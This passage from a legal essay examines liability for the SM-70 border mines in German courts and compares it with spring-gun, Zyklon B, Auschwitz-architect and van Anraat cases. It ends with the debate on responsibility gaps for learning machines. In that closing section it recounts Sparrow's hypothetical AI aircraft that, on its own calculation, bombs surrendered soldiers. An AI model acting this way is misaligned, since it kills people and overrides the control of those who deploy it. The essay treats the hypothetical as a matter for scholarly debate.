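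The BGH set aside the acquittals and sent the case to the Rostock Regional Court for a new trial. After 2001, an officer who had worked on the mines could no longer expect a court to accept his belief in what the party taught as an excuse.

### The technicians' trial of 2004

*Shooting Germans* (Tzortzis, 2004) gives the fullest account of the Berlin trial. It describes the defendants as former "military technicians" aged 63 to 71, whom the court convicted as accessories to murder for helping to develop and maintain the SM-70, which had killed four people trying to cross the border in the 1980s. *Germans mark 15th year since fall of Berlin Wall*, in The Irish Times, describes them as former border guards on a team that built and maintained the devices, and gives the crime as attempted murder. *No jail for Berlin Wall 'desk murderers'* (Legalbrief, 2004), a summary of an article in The Scotsman,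 says they ordered the installation of the mines.

These descriptions of the men's work are less contradictory than they look. In the Schönberg regiment, the officers who dealt with the upkeep of the mines also drafted the orders, and a staff engineer could easily have improved a device, written its servicing rules and arranged its installation. The defendants were between about 29 and 37 when the first SM-70s went up in 1970, so they could have contributed to the original design as well as to later work, though they probably weren't in charge of the original design. None of the reports describes what each of the four did, so it is impossible to tell whether the court would have convicted a man who had only designed the device and never helped to keep it running.

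All four seem to have been in the military. The verdict did not settle whether the civilians who made the mines at the Kapen plant were criminally liable.

The official totals support the view that the four technicians were officers. Two days after the verdict, Tzortzis counted 128 convictions in the Berlin border cases, including 38 military leaders. Hertle's final count is 132, including 42 military leaders, and the two counts match for politicians and guards. The simplest explanation is that the earlier count left out the technicians and Hertle counted them as military leaders. If so, his range of sentences for military leaders, which starts at six months, does not cover them.

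The reports also differ about the offence, but "accessory" is almost certainly right. Two of the three accounts use it, and it fits people who worked on a device that others hung on the fence. "Attempted murder" does not fit because all four victims died.

"Murder" is harder to interpret, because West German law would require an aggravating feature and none of the reports mentions one. But the East German code used the word for killings that West German law treats as intentional homicide (*Totschlag*). In its 2005 judgment on the Gartenschläger case, the BGH referred to the same killing both as murder under section 112 of the East German code and as *Totschlag* under section 212 of the West German one. Berlin judges also cited both sections in May 2004, when they convicted a defendant over a shooting at the Wall in 1986. An extract from Landgericht Berlin's *Urteil des Landgerichts Berlin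 in der Strafsache gegen Dietmar S. vom 10.5.2004* (2004) shows that the verdict was *Totschlag*, with a suspended sentence of ten months. The technicians were therefore accessories to intentional killing, whichever term the court used.

The last SM-70 was gone by the end of 1984, so the Irish Times is probably wrong about a detail of one of the cases. It reported that three teenage friends ran into SM-70s in 1985 and that two of them died. Either the escape took place earlier or a different weapon killed the two young men. The article also refers to "automatic machine-guns" on the border, which did not exist, so a wrong date would not be surprising.

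### Why the court imposed no punishment

The Irish Times and Legalbrief report that the court cited the men's age and the time that had passed as its reasons for sparing them prison. According to Tzortzis, the prosecutor said the men were not "ice-cold, inhuman" killers like others in the military leadership, and wanted only a "symbolic conviction".

Age cannot fully explain the leniency shown to the technicians, because Kessler was 73 when the Berlin court sentenced him to seven and a half years. Their lower rank and influence, and the eleven years between the two verdicts, explain it better. The court had been similarly lenient with other defendants in the year of the technicians' verdict. It had imposed no punishment on Häber in May, and in August it had suspended the sentences of Lorenz and Böhme, citing their advanced age, according to Expatica. But Häber had tried to change the border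 regime from inside, and no report suggests that the technicians had.

None of the newspapers names the provision that allowed the court to convict without punishing. It may have been in the East German code, which the court had applied to Lorenz and Böhme because it was milder. That would also explain why the press wrote of murder, but English-language newspapers often call any intentional killing murder, so this remains a guess.

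The outcome pleased few people. Harald Strunz, who headed an umbrella organisation for victims of the East German regime, told Tzortzis that the law had "completely failed in its duty". Christoph Schaefgen, who had led Berlin's prosecutions of East German crimes until he retired, regretted the decision and blamed it on fading political interest. Bernhard Jahntz, the prosecutor in most of the border trials, was satisfied with the convictions but thought the punishments were inconsistent, with guards often receiving harsher sentences than the politicians.

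### When technical work becomes aid to a killing

The presiding judge, Gabriele Strobel, found that the four men knew the devices existed solely to kill anyone who tried to flee. Their knowledge matters because much of what technicians do, such as testing components, repairing wiring and writing manuals, is lawful in other settings. Criminal lawyers have long argued about when such everyday work makes someone an accessory, using examples such as the shopkeeper who sells a screwdriver to a burglar.

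In German courts, a helper's liability depends mainly on what he knew. The BGH adopted a rule that draws on Roxin's work, and applied it in August 2000 to bank staff who had helped customers move money abroad anonymously. If the helper knows that the person he is helping aims exclusively to commit a crime, the help is punishable however ordinary it looks. A helper who merely thinks his work might serve a crime is normally not an accessory. The exception is a helper who sees such a high risk of crime that, by going ahead, he makes it his business to support someone evidently inclined to commit one.

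Strobel's finding puts the technicians in the category of certain knowledge. Like the Council members, they did not have to know who would die or when. Arguing that other engineers would have done the same work would not have helped them, because the BGH had rejected Krenz's defense that he would have been outvoted.

Taken literally, though, the finding goes further than the other judgments. The BGH believed that the Council would have been content if nobody had died. Baumgarten, the head of the border troops, went much further in the opposite direction when he told the court at his own trial in 1996, "The mines on the border weren't laid to kill people," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Generals Get Prison in Germany*. He said the barriers followed the principles of national defence.

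A technician could have been guilty without knowing that the purpose was to kill, because the BGH's rule requires the use to be exclusively criminal, and a use can be criminal even if nobody wants deaths. Hanging the SM-70 on the fence to stop fugitives was a crime if those responsible accepted that fugitives would die, so it was enough for a technician to know that the device was meant for that fence and could kill. Baumgarten's argument would have helped the technicians only if the device had really had a military purpose, which would have made their work ambiguous.

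The barrier's construction made that hard to believe, because the SM-70 hung where it would hit people who had already crossed East Germany's own border strip. Anyone who worked on the mounting or the trip wires could see which direction the expected victims would come from. Most designers know less about how others will use their products.

The PPM-2 shows how a man who laid a mine could be convicted while its designer was not. It was an ordinary anti-personnel mine, which an army could also use against enemy soldiers. Its designer might have suspected that the border troops would use it against civilians, but under the BGH's rule suspicion without knowledge is usually not enough. Captain M., by contrast, knew where his company was laying the mines and why.

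A weakness of the rule is that it rewards people for not asking questions. In a state as secretive as East Germany, an engineer who receives specifications without explanation may honestly know very little. The exception for obvious risks limits this problem, but a judge must still decide how likely a crime must have seemed to someone who avoided finding out. The technicians' case did not raise this difficulty, at least on the facts that Strobel found.

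### The man who took the devices down

The last case in this group concerned an officer who had guarded the devices. He commanded the special Stasi company that was waiting for Michael Gartenschläger when Gartenschläger went back to the fence for a third SM-70 on 30 April 1976. Prosecutors later charged the officer with intentional homicide, committed jointly and through others.

The evidence of a plan to kill was strong. On 24 April the commander had chosen eleven men he considered best suited to the task, and later brought in eight more. As the expert on ambushes, he took part in the meeting that settled the details and suggested improvements. A lieutenant colonel was in overall command. The commander's written plan gave the aim as arresting or "destroying" the culprits. It also required his men to fire parallel to the border, evidently so that no bullets would land in West Germany.

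Gartenschläger came with two helpers. They had blackened their faces with shoe polish, and all three had loaded guns. When they noticed new floodlights and heard suspicious noises, the helpers wanted to give up. Gartenschläger decided to set off a mine at the corner of the fence instead of stealing it, to show the East Germans that he had struck again. He crept forward with his pistol drawn.

Four men were lying in the dark about five metres in front of the fence. One of them had put his rifle down against orders and may have fallen asleep. When he saw Gartenschläger a few metres away, he reached for it, making a metallic noise. The trial court could not rule out that Gartenschläger then fired first. All four men fired on automatic. Three bullets hit him in the upper body, one in the heart, and the men went on firing for several seconds after he fell. The Stasi gave all four a medal they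 were not allowed to wear.

The possibility that Gartenschläger had fired first decided the case. Courts must resolve such doubts in the defendant's favour, so the judges had to assume that the four men had acted in self-defence, which was also lawful under East German law. The Schwerin Regional Court had already acquitted three of them on similar grounds, and prosecutors had dropped the case against the fourth. The commander had planned a killing, but he could not be guilty of taking part in a crime if the men had shot Gartenschläger in self-defence and not as planned.

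Graupner (2005), in *Last Berlin Wall Shooting Case Closes*, names the commander as Wolfgang Singer and writes that he shot Gartenschläger himself and pleaded self-defence. According to the BGH, his men fired the shots, and the self-defence at issue was theirs.

The result is hard to accept, because the commander had helped to place armed men in the dark with orders to kill if an arrest failed. It also shows a difference between shootings and deaths caused by a mine. A person who fires may have a justification that applies only to him at that moment, and it can protect the people who sent him. Nobody could raise that possibility for the fugitives whom the SM-70 killed, because the soldiers who hung the mines were not under attack at the time.

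The Berlin Regional Court concluded in April 2003 that the commander was guilty only of an unsuccessful attempt to incite others to murder. Under East German law the maximum penalty for this was two years, and the time limit for prosecution had expired in October 2000. The court therefore ended the proceedings without a verdict, and the prosecutors appealed.

On 16 February 2005 the BGH agreed that his conduct had been unlawful. It held that the principles it had developed for the killing of fugitives also applied to the killing of someone who was dismantling a device, because the operation protected the same border regime. The Stasi's internal rules on firearms could not justify his conduct.

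The judges then considered whether the commander could be held liable under West German law instead, since the intended victim was a West German citizen. Attempted incitement to murder had no time limit, but it required treachery towards an unsuspecting victim. Gartenschläger and his helpers had armed themselves because they expected trouble, and nothing suggested that the commander had thought otherwise. That left attempted incitement to ordinary intentional homicide, which had a time limit of 20 years. The limit expired on 29 April 1996, ten weeks before the authorities told the commander on 8 July that they were investigating him, so he could no longer be prosecuted for that offence.

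The prosecutors' appeal left him better off, because the BGH replaced the Regional Court's decision with an acquittal and ordered the state to pay his costs. Under German procedure, if the more serious charge cannot be proved, the court must acquit, even if a time limit prevents a conviction on the lesser one.

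## How have other courts judged trap-setters and suppliers of the means of killing?

The border trials were unusual because the courts of one state judged people who had served another state that no longer existed. Courts in other countries have faced similar questions without that complication. English and American judges have ruled on property owners who rigged guns to fire at intruders, and British, Austrian and Dutch courts have tried people who supplied or designed the means of mass killing.

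### Spring guns in England

In the early nineteenth century, English landowners set spring guns in their woods to keep out poachers. Like the SM-70, a spring gun fired when someone disturbed a wire. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), the judges held that a trespasser who knew a wood contained spring guns could not claim damages after accidentally stepping on a wire. The decision caused such protest that Parliament overrode it seven years later, according to the historical summary in the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Ceballos* (1974).

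Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament, includes arguments for and against the bill. Charles Tennyson, who introduced it, told the House of Commons on 23 March 1827 that spring guns had recently caused a multitude of dreadful accidents. He said he could not name one in which the gun had hit the kind of trespasser its owner had in mind. An opponent, whose speech is in Hansard's *Spring Guns Bill*, replied that a thief who ignored a warning notice caused his own injury. He added that the guns were meant to deter theft, and that hitting an innocent man did this as completely as hitting a guilty one.

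The second argument rests openly on deterrence, which is also the strongest reason to reject the guns. If deterrence is enough to justify shooting, it does not matter who the victim is or what he was doing. The BGH took the opposite view in 1992, when it counted the wish to frighten others among its reasons for calling the border shootings arbitrary. The argument about warning notices is stronger, since someone who reads a notice and goes on has taken a known risk, but it did not cover people who could not read or who got lost in the dark.

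Parliament made it a misdemeanour in 1827 to set a spring gun with intent to cause grievous bodily harm, but exempted guns that protected a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise. During the debate on an earlier bill in April 1826, Sir George Chetwynd had warned, according to Hansard, that a man who set a gun in his own home might be convicted of manslaughter and banished for life. The exemption used place and time as a rough substitute for judgment, presumably because a stranger inside a house at night is much more likely to be a burglar than a stranger in a wood. Market gardeners near London also wanted an exemption so they could frighten off boys who robbed their walled gardens, but the 1827 law did not give them one.

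That law is section 31 of the *Offences Against the Person Act 1861*, which punished anyone who set a spring gun or mantrap, or caused someone else to set it, intending it to kill or seriously injure a trespasser or anyone else who touched it. The maximum sentence was three years' penal servitude. The offence was complete once the device was in place, so prosecutors did not have to show that it had hurt anybody. They could also prosecute a landowner who had sent his gamekeeper to set one. German prosecutors in the border cases had to connect each defendant to particular deaths and injuries, but they could seek much longer sentences.

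### The older American rule and *People v. Ceballos*

American courts held owners liable for the harm their trap guns did, unless the intruder was in fact doing something that would have entitled the owner to kill or injure him in person. They allowed this exception on the reasoning that a person may do indirectly whatever he may do directly.

The exception protected the owner of a trap gun only if the intruder really was dangerous, so the owner bore the risk that the gun would shoot someone who was not. By contrast, someone who shoots in person can often rely on a reasonable belief that he is in danger, even if he turns out to be wrong.

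Courts applied this rule in both civil and criminal cases. The best-known American spring-gun case, *Katko v. Briney* (1971), was a civil suit. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a man wounded by a shotgun in an unoccupied farmhouse, but it did not decide whether the owners had committed a crime.

In *People v. Ceballos*, a California jury convicted Don Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon after a trap gun he had set shot a 16-year-old boy in the face. Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo and kept about $2,500 worth of property there. Someone stole tools from his home in March 1970, and on 12 May he found a bent lock and pry marks on the garage doors. The next day he mounted a loaded .22 pistol inside, aimed it at the centre of the doors and wired it to fire if one of them was opened several inches. On the afternoon of 15 May, while he was out, the boy came back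 to the house with a 15-year-old. Neither had a gun or a knife. The older boy removed the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door, which fired the pistol. He survived, and the trial judge put Ceballos on probation.

Ceballos appealed, arguing that he could lawfully have shot the boy if he had been at home, because the boy was committing burglary. The court unanimously upheld the conviction and declined to apply the older rule in criminal cases.

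One reason the Californian judges gave was that a person who is present may realise that he does not need to use deadly force, whereas a trap gun cannot. They wrote that a trap gun is "without mercy or discretion" and endangers children, firefighters and police officers as well as burglars. The Berlin Regional Court likewise held in 1993 that mines could not assess proportionality. The German judges drew this idea from the detailed conditions in the Border Act, but the Californian judges had no comparable statute on trap guns, so the idea does not depend on German law.

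The other reason was that a criminal law should tell people in advance what they may do, and the older rule did not. This argument came from a commentary on the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code that American legal scholars wrote for state legislatures. Under the older rule, a man who wired a pistol to his door would be innocent if an armed robber opened it and guilty if a teenager did, although he had done the same thing in both cases.

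The judges added that Ceballos would have lost even under the older rule. They read California's law as allowing deadly force only against crimes that threatened death or serious injury, and this burglary threatened neither, because only the two boys were on the premises. On this reasoning, a trap gun in an empty building can hardly ever be lawful, since there is nobody inside for an intruder to endanger.

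In an earlier Californian civil suit, an appeal court held that a cafe owner was justified in killing a burglar, although he had hidden inside the cafe after dark and shot the man without warning, giving him no more chance than a trap gun would have. The Supreme Court of California later distinguished the case mainly because somebody besides the burglars was on the premises. That is a real difference, but a person's presence makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it. Guards at the German border, for example, sometimes fired wide and sometimes aimed at the chest.

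American courts did not all agree with California. Judges in South Carolina and Washington made remarks supporting its position on empty houses, while decisions in Missouri, Alabama and Connecticut rejected it. The courts disagreed about when an owner has a justification. No court in either group treated the shot as the gun's own act, or thought it mattered that the owner had not known who would come. The BGH took the same approach to the people who mounted the SM-70.

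Ceballos mounted, aimed and wired the pistol himself, so his case gives no guidance on dividing responsibility among several people. The cases about suppliers address that question.

### The Zyklon B trial

Zyklon B was a pesticide made almost entirely of prussic acid. The German army used it mainly to kill lice, but the SS also used it to murder prisoners in gas chambers. Bruno Tesch owned Tesch & Stabenow, a Hamburg firm that took the orders for the gas east of the Elbe, trained people to use it and sent out technicians. The manufacturer shipped the gas directly to customers. A British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the firm's senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn, from 1 to 8 March 1946. They were charged with supplying gas to kill Allied nationals in concentration camps, knowing that this was its use.

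Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses was not a war crime unless the supplier necessarily intended it to kill people. *The Zyklon B Case*, the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report of the trial, describes the judge advocate's advice to the court on the law. He told its members that they had to be sure of three facts: that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied the gas, and that the accused had known what it was for. He did not ask whether the gas had other uses, so its lawful use could help the defendants only by casting doubt on what they knew.

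On the second fact, the defence suggested that another firm might have supplied the gas at Auschwitz. This was hard to believe because Tesch had sworn that his firm had the sole right to supply Zyklon B in that area (The National Archives, *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*).

The evidence of Tesch's knowledge came from his own staff. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that in the autumn of 1942 he had read Tesch's report of a conversation with leading members of the army. They had told Tesch that burying the growing number of Jews being shot was unhygienic, and he had proposed killing people with prussic acid in closed rooms, as his firm did with vermin. Sehm said he copied the passage but burned the copy the next day on a friend's advice. A stenographer said Tesch had told her in about June 1942 that people were being killed this way, and that he had seemed as shocked as she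 was. Tesch denied all of it, and his lawyer reasonably asked why such a careful man would leave a state secret in an open office file.

No witness linked Weinbacher to any such report or conversation. The prosecution argued that he ran the firm for as many as 200 days a year while Tesch travelled, and must have known whatever Tesch knew. It also relied on the quantities of gas for Auschwitz, which had reached nearly two tons a month by early 1944. Weinbacher's lawyer answered that killing insects takes far more gas than killing people, so even a million murders would have made little difference to the orders. This is a good reply, and it leaves the case against Weinbacher resting largely on his position in the firm. The judge advocate told the court that there was no direct evidence of what Weinbacher knew, and that the prosecution relied instead on the "general atmosphere and conditions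 of the firm".

The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and the British hanged both. It acquitted Drosihn, who had inspected delousing chambers in several camps and, by his own account, had told Tesch that he had seen things there contrary to human dignity. The judge advocate had said that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew, if he had no power to influence or prevent the deliveries. The charge was supplying gas, and Drosihn did not arrange the supply, so his acquittal does not protect technicians in general. The East German technicians convicted in 2004, by contrast, had worked on the device itself.

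### The architects of Auschwitz

Walter Dejaco and Fritz Ertl were SS officers in the construction office at Auschwitz. Dejaco headed its planning section from 1941, and Ertl was a senior building official there until January 1943. Hermann Langbein, an Auschwitz survivor, filed a complaint against them in 1961. Prosecutors in Vienna at first wanted a large trial like the one in Frankfurt, which had more than 20 defendants, but *Realms of Oblivion* (Allen, 2007) describes how they narrowed the case until only Dejaco and Ertl were left. The trial opened on 18 January 1972, with the public benches empty.

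Prosecutors charged both men with taking part in mass murder by planning, building and maintaining the gas chambers and crematoria. They also accused Dejaco of beating and shooting prisoners, but the jury found this unproved. The JTA news agency's report *Austrian Jury Acquits Two Ex-Nazis* says that the drawings shown in court all bore Dejaco's signature and included lifts to carry corpses from the gas chambers to the ovens.

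Dejaco said that architects in Berlin had drawn the original plans and that he had signed drawings from other sections without studying them. He said he took the ventilated rooms for mortuaries, which the camp needed because of a typhus epidemic. He also claimed he had never visited the building sites, though he admitted cycling out one Sunday to look at a finished crematorium. A report in his own name proved that in September 1942 he had travelled to Łódź with the camp's commandant, Rudolf Höss, to inspect an installation for burning bodies. He admitted the trip but said he had only measured a charcoal kiln.

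Eight lay jurors decided whether the men were guilty. The court asked them whether each man had taken a direct and active part in the murders and, if not, whether he had contributed in a more remote way, which was also a crime. All eight answered no to the first question for both men. In Ertl's case they explained that planning and building the crematoria was not direct participation, and that there was no proof he had helped to maintain them.

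On the second question the jurors cleared Dejaco by five votes to three. The majority relied on an expert's opinion that nobody could tell from the plans that two of the killing sites were for gassing, and on testimony that the construction office had probably not built those sites. They also did not regard Dejaco as a driving force. On the same question the jurors voted five to three against Ertl. The majority believed that he had known nothing until the middle of 1942 but had then gradually understood the crime. All eight nevertheless excused him because he had acted under duress from orders and had done what he could to get away from Auschwitz. Both men went free. JTA reported that the jury had also accepted a plea of military orders from Dejaco, but in their written reasons the jurors excused only Ertl on that ground.

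Dejaco was acquitted because the jury did not think prosecutors had proved his guilt, and Ertl was acquitted although five jurors thought they had proved his. Dejaco had headed the planning section and gone with the commandant to study the burning of corpses, so it is hard to believe he did not know what the buildings were for. *The Punishment of Nazi Crimes in Austria after 1955*, from the DÖW, an Austrian research centre on resistance and Nazi persecution, describes "a series of obviously false verdicts" in the 1960s and 1970s. The jury also lacked evidence that historians have since seen. According to auschwitz.at's *Fritz Ertl*, many of the construction office's files were in a closed archive in Moscow at the time.

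### Mustard gas for Iraq

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq more than 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol between 1985 and early 1988. Manufacturers use this chemical in inks and textile dyeing, but one further reaction turns it into mustard gas. Iraq used the gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians and against Kurds in northern Iraq, including at Halabja in March 1988.

In December 2005 the District Court of The Hague sentenced van Anraat to 15 years for complicity in war crimes. It found that the Iraqi campaign had been genocidal but acquitted him of complicity in genocide because, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, prosecutors had not proved he knew his deliveries would help to destroy the Kurds as a group. In 2007 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction and the acquittal and raised the sentence to 17 years.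 The Supreme Court later took off six months because the proceedings had lasted so long.

Under Dutch law, an accessory has the required intent if he knowingly accepts a reasonable chance that the crime will happen, a standard similar to Germany's conditional intent. The appeal judges went beyond this minimum and found that van Anraat knew Iraq was making mustard gas from his chemical, was fighting a long war and had already used the gas, according to the International Crimes Database.

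Van Anraat also disputed the link between his shipments and the attacks. The judges replied that an accessory's help need only make the crime easier, and found that his had been close to indispensable anyway. They concluded that the other suppliers had stopped by 1984 and that from 1985 Iraq depended entirely on him for new stocks (their conclusions appear at length in the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands*, 2010). The court therefore did not have to match a particular shell to a particular shipment. Selling for profit, with no sympathy for the attacks, did not excuse him, and the judges counted the profit against him at sentencing.

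The Court of Appeal also warned traders in weapons and their raw materials that they could become involved in the gravest crimes if they did not exercise "increased vigilance". This wording suggests that carelessness might be enough for a conviction, but the court convicted Van Anraat on the basis of what he knew. In 2013, a Dutch court awarded 16 victims €25,000 each in a separate civil case, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Dutch businessman Van Anraat sentenced to pay Euro 25.000,00 in damages*. That award adds nothing to the criminal finding.

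### Knowledge, lawful use and closeness

| Accused | Knowledge of the use | Lawful use of the product | Who stood between him and the harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceballos | Set the gun to fire at intruders | None for a pistol wired to a door | Nobody | Probation |
| Tesch | Staff testified to his own words | Pest control | The SS | Death |
| Weinbacher | Inferred from his position | Pest control | The SS | Death |
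| Drosihn | Disputed | Pest control | His employer and the SS | Acquitted |
| Dejaco | Not proved, in the jury's view | Mortuaries, by his account | Builders and the SS | Acquitted |
| Ertl | From mid-1942, in the jury's view | None for a gas chamber | Builders and the SS | Excused and acquitted |
| Van Anraat | Knew of the gas and its use in war | Inks and textiles | Iraq's weapons makers and armed forces | 16½ years |

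Knowledge matters most. Each court that convicted a supplier found that he had known how the buyer was using the product. He also had to know about the particular crime charged. Van Anraat was acquitted of complicity in genocide because, although he knew about gas attacks, prosecutors could not prove he knew about a plan to destroy a people. Knowledge was not always enough to convict. The jury excused Ertl even though he knew, and the judge advocate thought knowledge irrelevant for a man in Drosihn's position unless he could affect the supply.

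A product's lawful use protected its sellers less than one might expect. Zyklon B and thiodiglycol both had ordinary customers, yet the men who sold them received the heaviest sentences in the table, while the designers of gas chambers, which have no innocent purpose, went free. These outcomes make sense if lawful use is only evidence about a defendant's state of mind. A pesticide seller can plausibly say he thought his product would be used to kill lice, but the excuse fails once a witness has heard him discuss killing people. Dejaco had to invent a lawful purpose for the rooms on his drawings before he could claim ignorance.

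Closeness to the killing affected how courts classified a defendant's part more than whether they found him guilty. Ceballos was a perpetrator because, once he had set his trap, only the boy who opened the door had to act for the injury to happen. Captain M. was in the same position after he had laid his mines. The suppliers were accessories, since other people had to decide to use the gas. Neither those decisions nor the argument by Tesch's lawyer that the SS would have found another way cleared the suppliers. Distance can lower the maximum penalty, as it did for van Anraat under Dutch law, but the British court still sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death. The Vienna jurors gave distance the most weight, but even they treated a designer's remote contribution as a possible crime.

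Seven defendants in four trials cannot establish a rule. The trials took place under different laws over six decades, before army officers, lay jurors and professional judges, and the British court gave no reasons to compare with the others. Prosecutors also choose whom to charge, so suppliers whose knowledge was harder to prove may never have been tried. It would be wrong to discard the Vienna verdict merely because it does not fit the pattern. The independent grounds for doubting it concern the evidence about Dejaco and the excuse for Ertl, and neither amounts to a rule that designers are immune.

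Agreement with Germany on trap-setters is fairly strong: English legislators, Californian judges and the BGH all blamed the person who set the device, for much the same reasons. On suppliers, the convictions of Tesch and van Anraat fit the BGH's rule that ordinary-looking help becomes criminal when the helper knows it serves a crime. Weinbacher's conviction fits only if one accepts the inference from his job that he knew. There is much less support abroad for convicting designers. Dejaco and Ertl are the only defendants in these foreign cases who worked on plans for the means of killing, and they were acquitted, so none of the cases matches the German convictions of the SM-70's technicians.

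## Does a machine that learns break the link between maker and death?

The SM-70 did not learn. Strain on its wire set it off in 1984 just as it had in 1973, so anyone who knew the device could predict what it would do. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and lawyers have asked whether the people behind a machine can still be blamed when its behaviour changes with experience. Some think such a machine could kill someone wrongfully and leave nobody whom a court could fairly punish, which they call a responsibility gap.

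### The case for a gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). The paper starts from the view that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and could have acted differently. This explains how people normally assign blame for machines. A manufacturer describes in a manual what the machine will do, and anyone who uses it as described takes over control and responsibility. In the same way, a man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is.

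Matthias argued that learning machines do not fit this arrangement, because their makers cannot say in advance what they will do. A programmer of conventional software writes each instruction and can find and correct every mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its maker can only feed it test cases and watch the results. Some machines also go on learning by trial and error after delivery, such as his example of a group of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. The lifts have to make some mistakes in order to improve, so careful programming would not have prevented their errors. If an executive waits half an hour on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting, the manufacturer could not have predicted it, and no operator gave a command that caused it.

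Matthias argued that human supervision does not solve the problem, because people often use these machines where no expert is available or where events move too fast for one to keep up. He concluded that society must either give up the machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

He conceded in one footnote that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling such lifts without a proper warning. In another, he wrote that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee against errors, so it does not help to settle who is responsible. Such figures matter much more in criminal law.

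Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the problem to war. He started from the premise that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. He imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It attacks for reasons of its own rather than through a targeting error, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

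Sparrow then considered who might answer for the bombing. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and a system that learns from experience will make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compared them to parents, who don't answer for what their grown-up children do. The commander is more like an officer who fires long-range artillery and answers for the shells that land off target. Sparrow accepted this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, he thought, the commander would be punished for a decision the commander did not make. Nobody can punish the machine either, because it cannot suffer in the way punishment requires. He concluded that it is wrong to use such weapons.

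Sparrow also remarked that anti-personnel mines already fail his test, since nobody who uses them takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. The border trials are good evidence against this formulation. Nobody decided that a particular 25-year-old should die at the fence in July 1974, yet the courts found several people responsible for his death because they had decided that the device would hit whoever came. A responsibility gap therefore requires not only that nobody chose the victim, but also that the people behind the machine could not have foreseen that it would do this kind of harm.

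### Is there really a gap?

Some critics think the problem rests on a confusion. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that Sparrow's argument depends on an incoherent idea, a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that the responsibility gap is an illusion that arises when people credit a system with partial agency. It holds that systems built to optimise a goal cannot bear responsibility, so all of it stays with people: designers answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting, and operators for checking the output.

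Sparrow answered the charge of incoherence with the example of child soldiers, who make real decisions but are too young to bear full blame for them. They show that an agent can fall between a tool and a responsible adult. The reply is fair, but it does little to support his conclusion. Under settled criminal law, an adult who uses a child to commit a crime is an indirect perpetrator precisely because the child is not responsible.

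The claim that responsibility stays with people identifies who could be to blame, but it does not show that any of them did wrong. If the designers, deployers and operators all took proper care, a conviction would punish someone merely for holding a position.

Other writers think the debate has mixed up several problems. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguished four gaps, which *AUDITA* (2026) lists as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. These roughly concern whether anyone deserves blame, whether anyone can explain to the people affected what happened, whether institutions can answer to the public, and whether the machines' builders and users feel obliged to prevent harm. A criminal trial deals mainly with blame. A government could close the other gaps without imprisoning anyone, through inquiries, record-keeping duties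 and better training.

*AUDITA* proposes one such measure, a system for certifying what AI agents did so that investigators can trace the cause of an accident. But a log of a machine's actions is weak evidence of what its owner was thinking. The minutes of the National Defence Council were so useful to prosecutors because they recorded what members had heard as well as how they had voted.

SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, makes a related distinction between state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility. A state can owe redress for an unlawful attack even if no individual committed a crime. In the border cases, East Germany no longer existed and could not be held responsible in the usual way, so accountability depended more on the trials of individuals.

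A third group accepts that there may be a gap but considers it tolerable. Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, points out that a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. On this view, autonomous weapons matter only if they widen the existing gap, and Heller expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

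This is the most practical of the replies. Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, answers it in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). Bo argues that nobody has reliable figures for human error in targeting, so nobody can say which gap is larger. An accuracy rate measured on one set of data also may not hold in new conditions. Armies mostly use AI to propose targets to people, so human and machine errors are hard to separate. Bo cites a report on Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza, in which a source described officers spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing.

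Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. A minister might resign on that basis, but a criminal court cannot convict someone merely for accepting responsibility. It has to find that he did something and knew enough about it.

Despite these replies, *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) still describes a debate between "fatalists", who follow Matthias, and people who propose ways to fill the gap. Matthias has shifted some of his attention from prediction to corporate power, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

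### The SM-70 and a machine that learns

Causation is the easiest link to establish. In German law an act causes a death if the death would not have happened without it. Somebody has to deploy a learning weapon, just as somebody had to mount the SM-70, so the weapon's ability to learn does not break causation in this basic sense.

Courts also ask whether the death came from the danger the defendant created or from something quite different. Bo warns that this could be impossible to establish when nobody can explain why a system acted as it did. This problem makes it harder to convict people further from the weapon than to convict its user. For example, a company might train an armed sentry, which the army retrains and which goes on adapting for six months before it shoots a farmer. To convict the officer who deployed it, prosecutors need only show that shooting the wrong person is a danger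 of deploying such a machine, but to convict an engineer over one faulty update, they must show that the update led to the shot.

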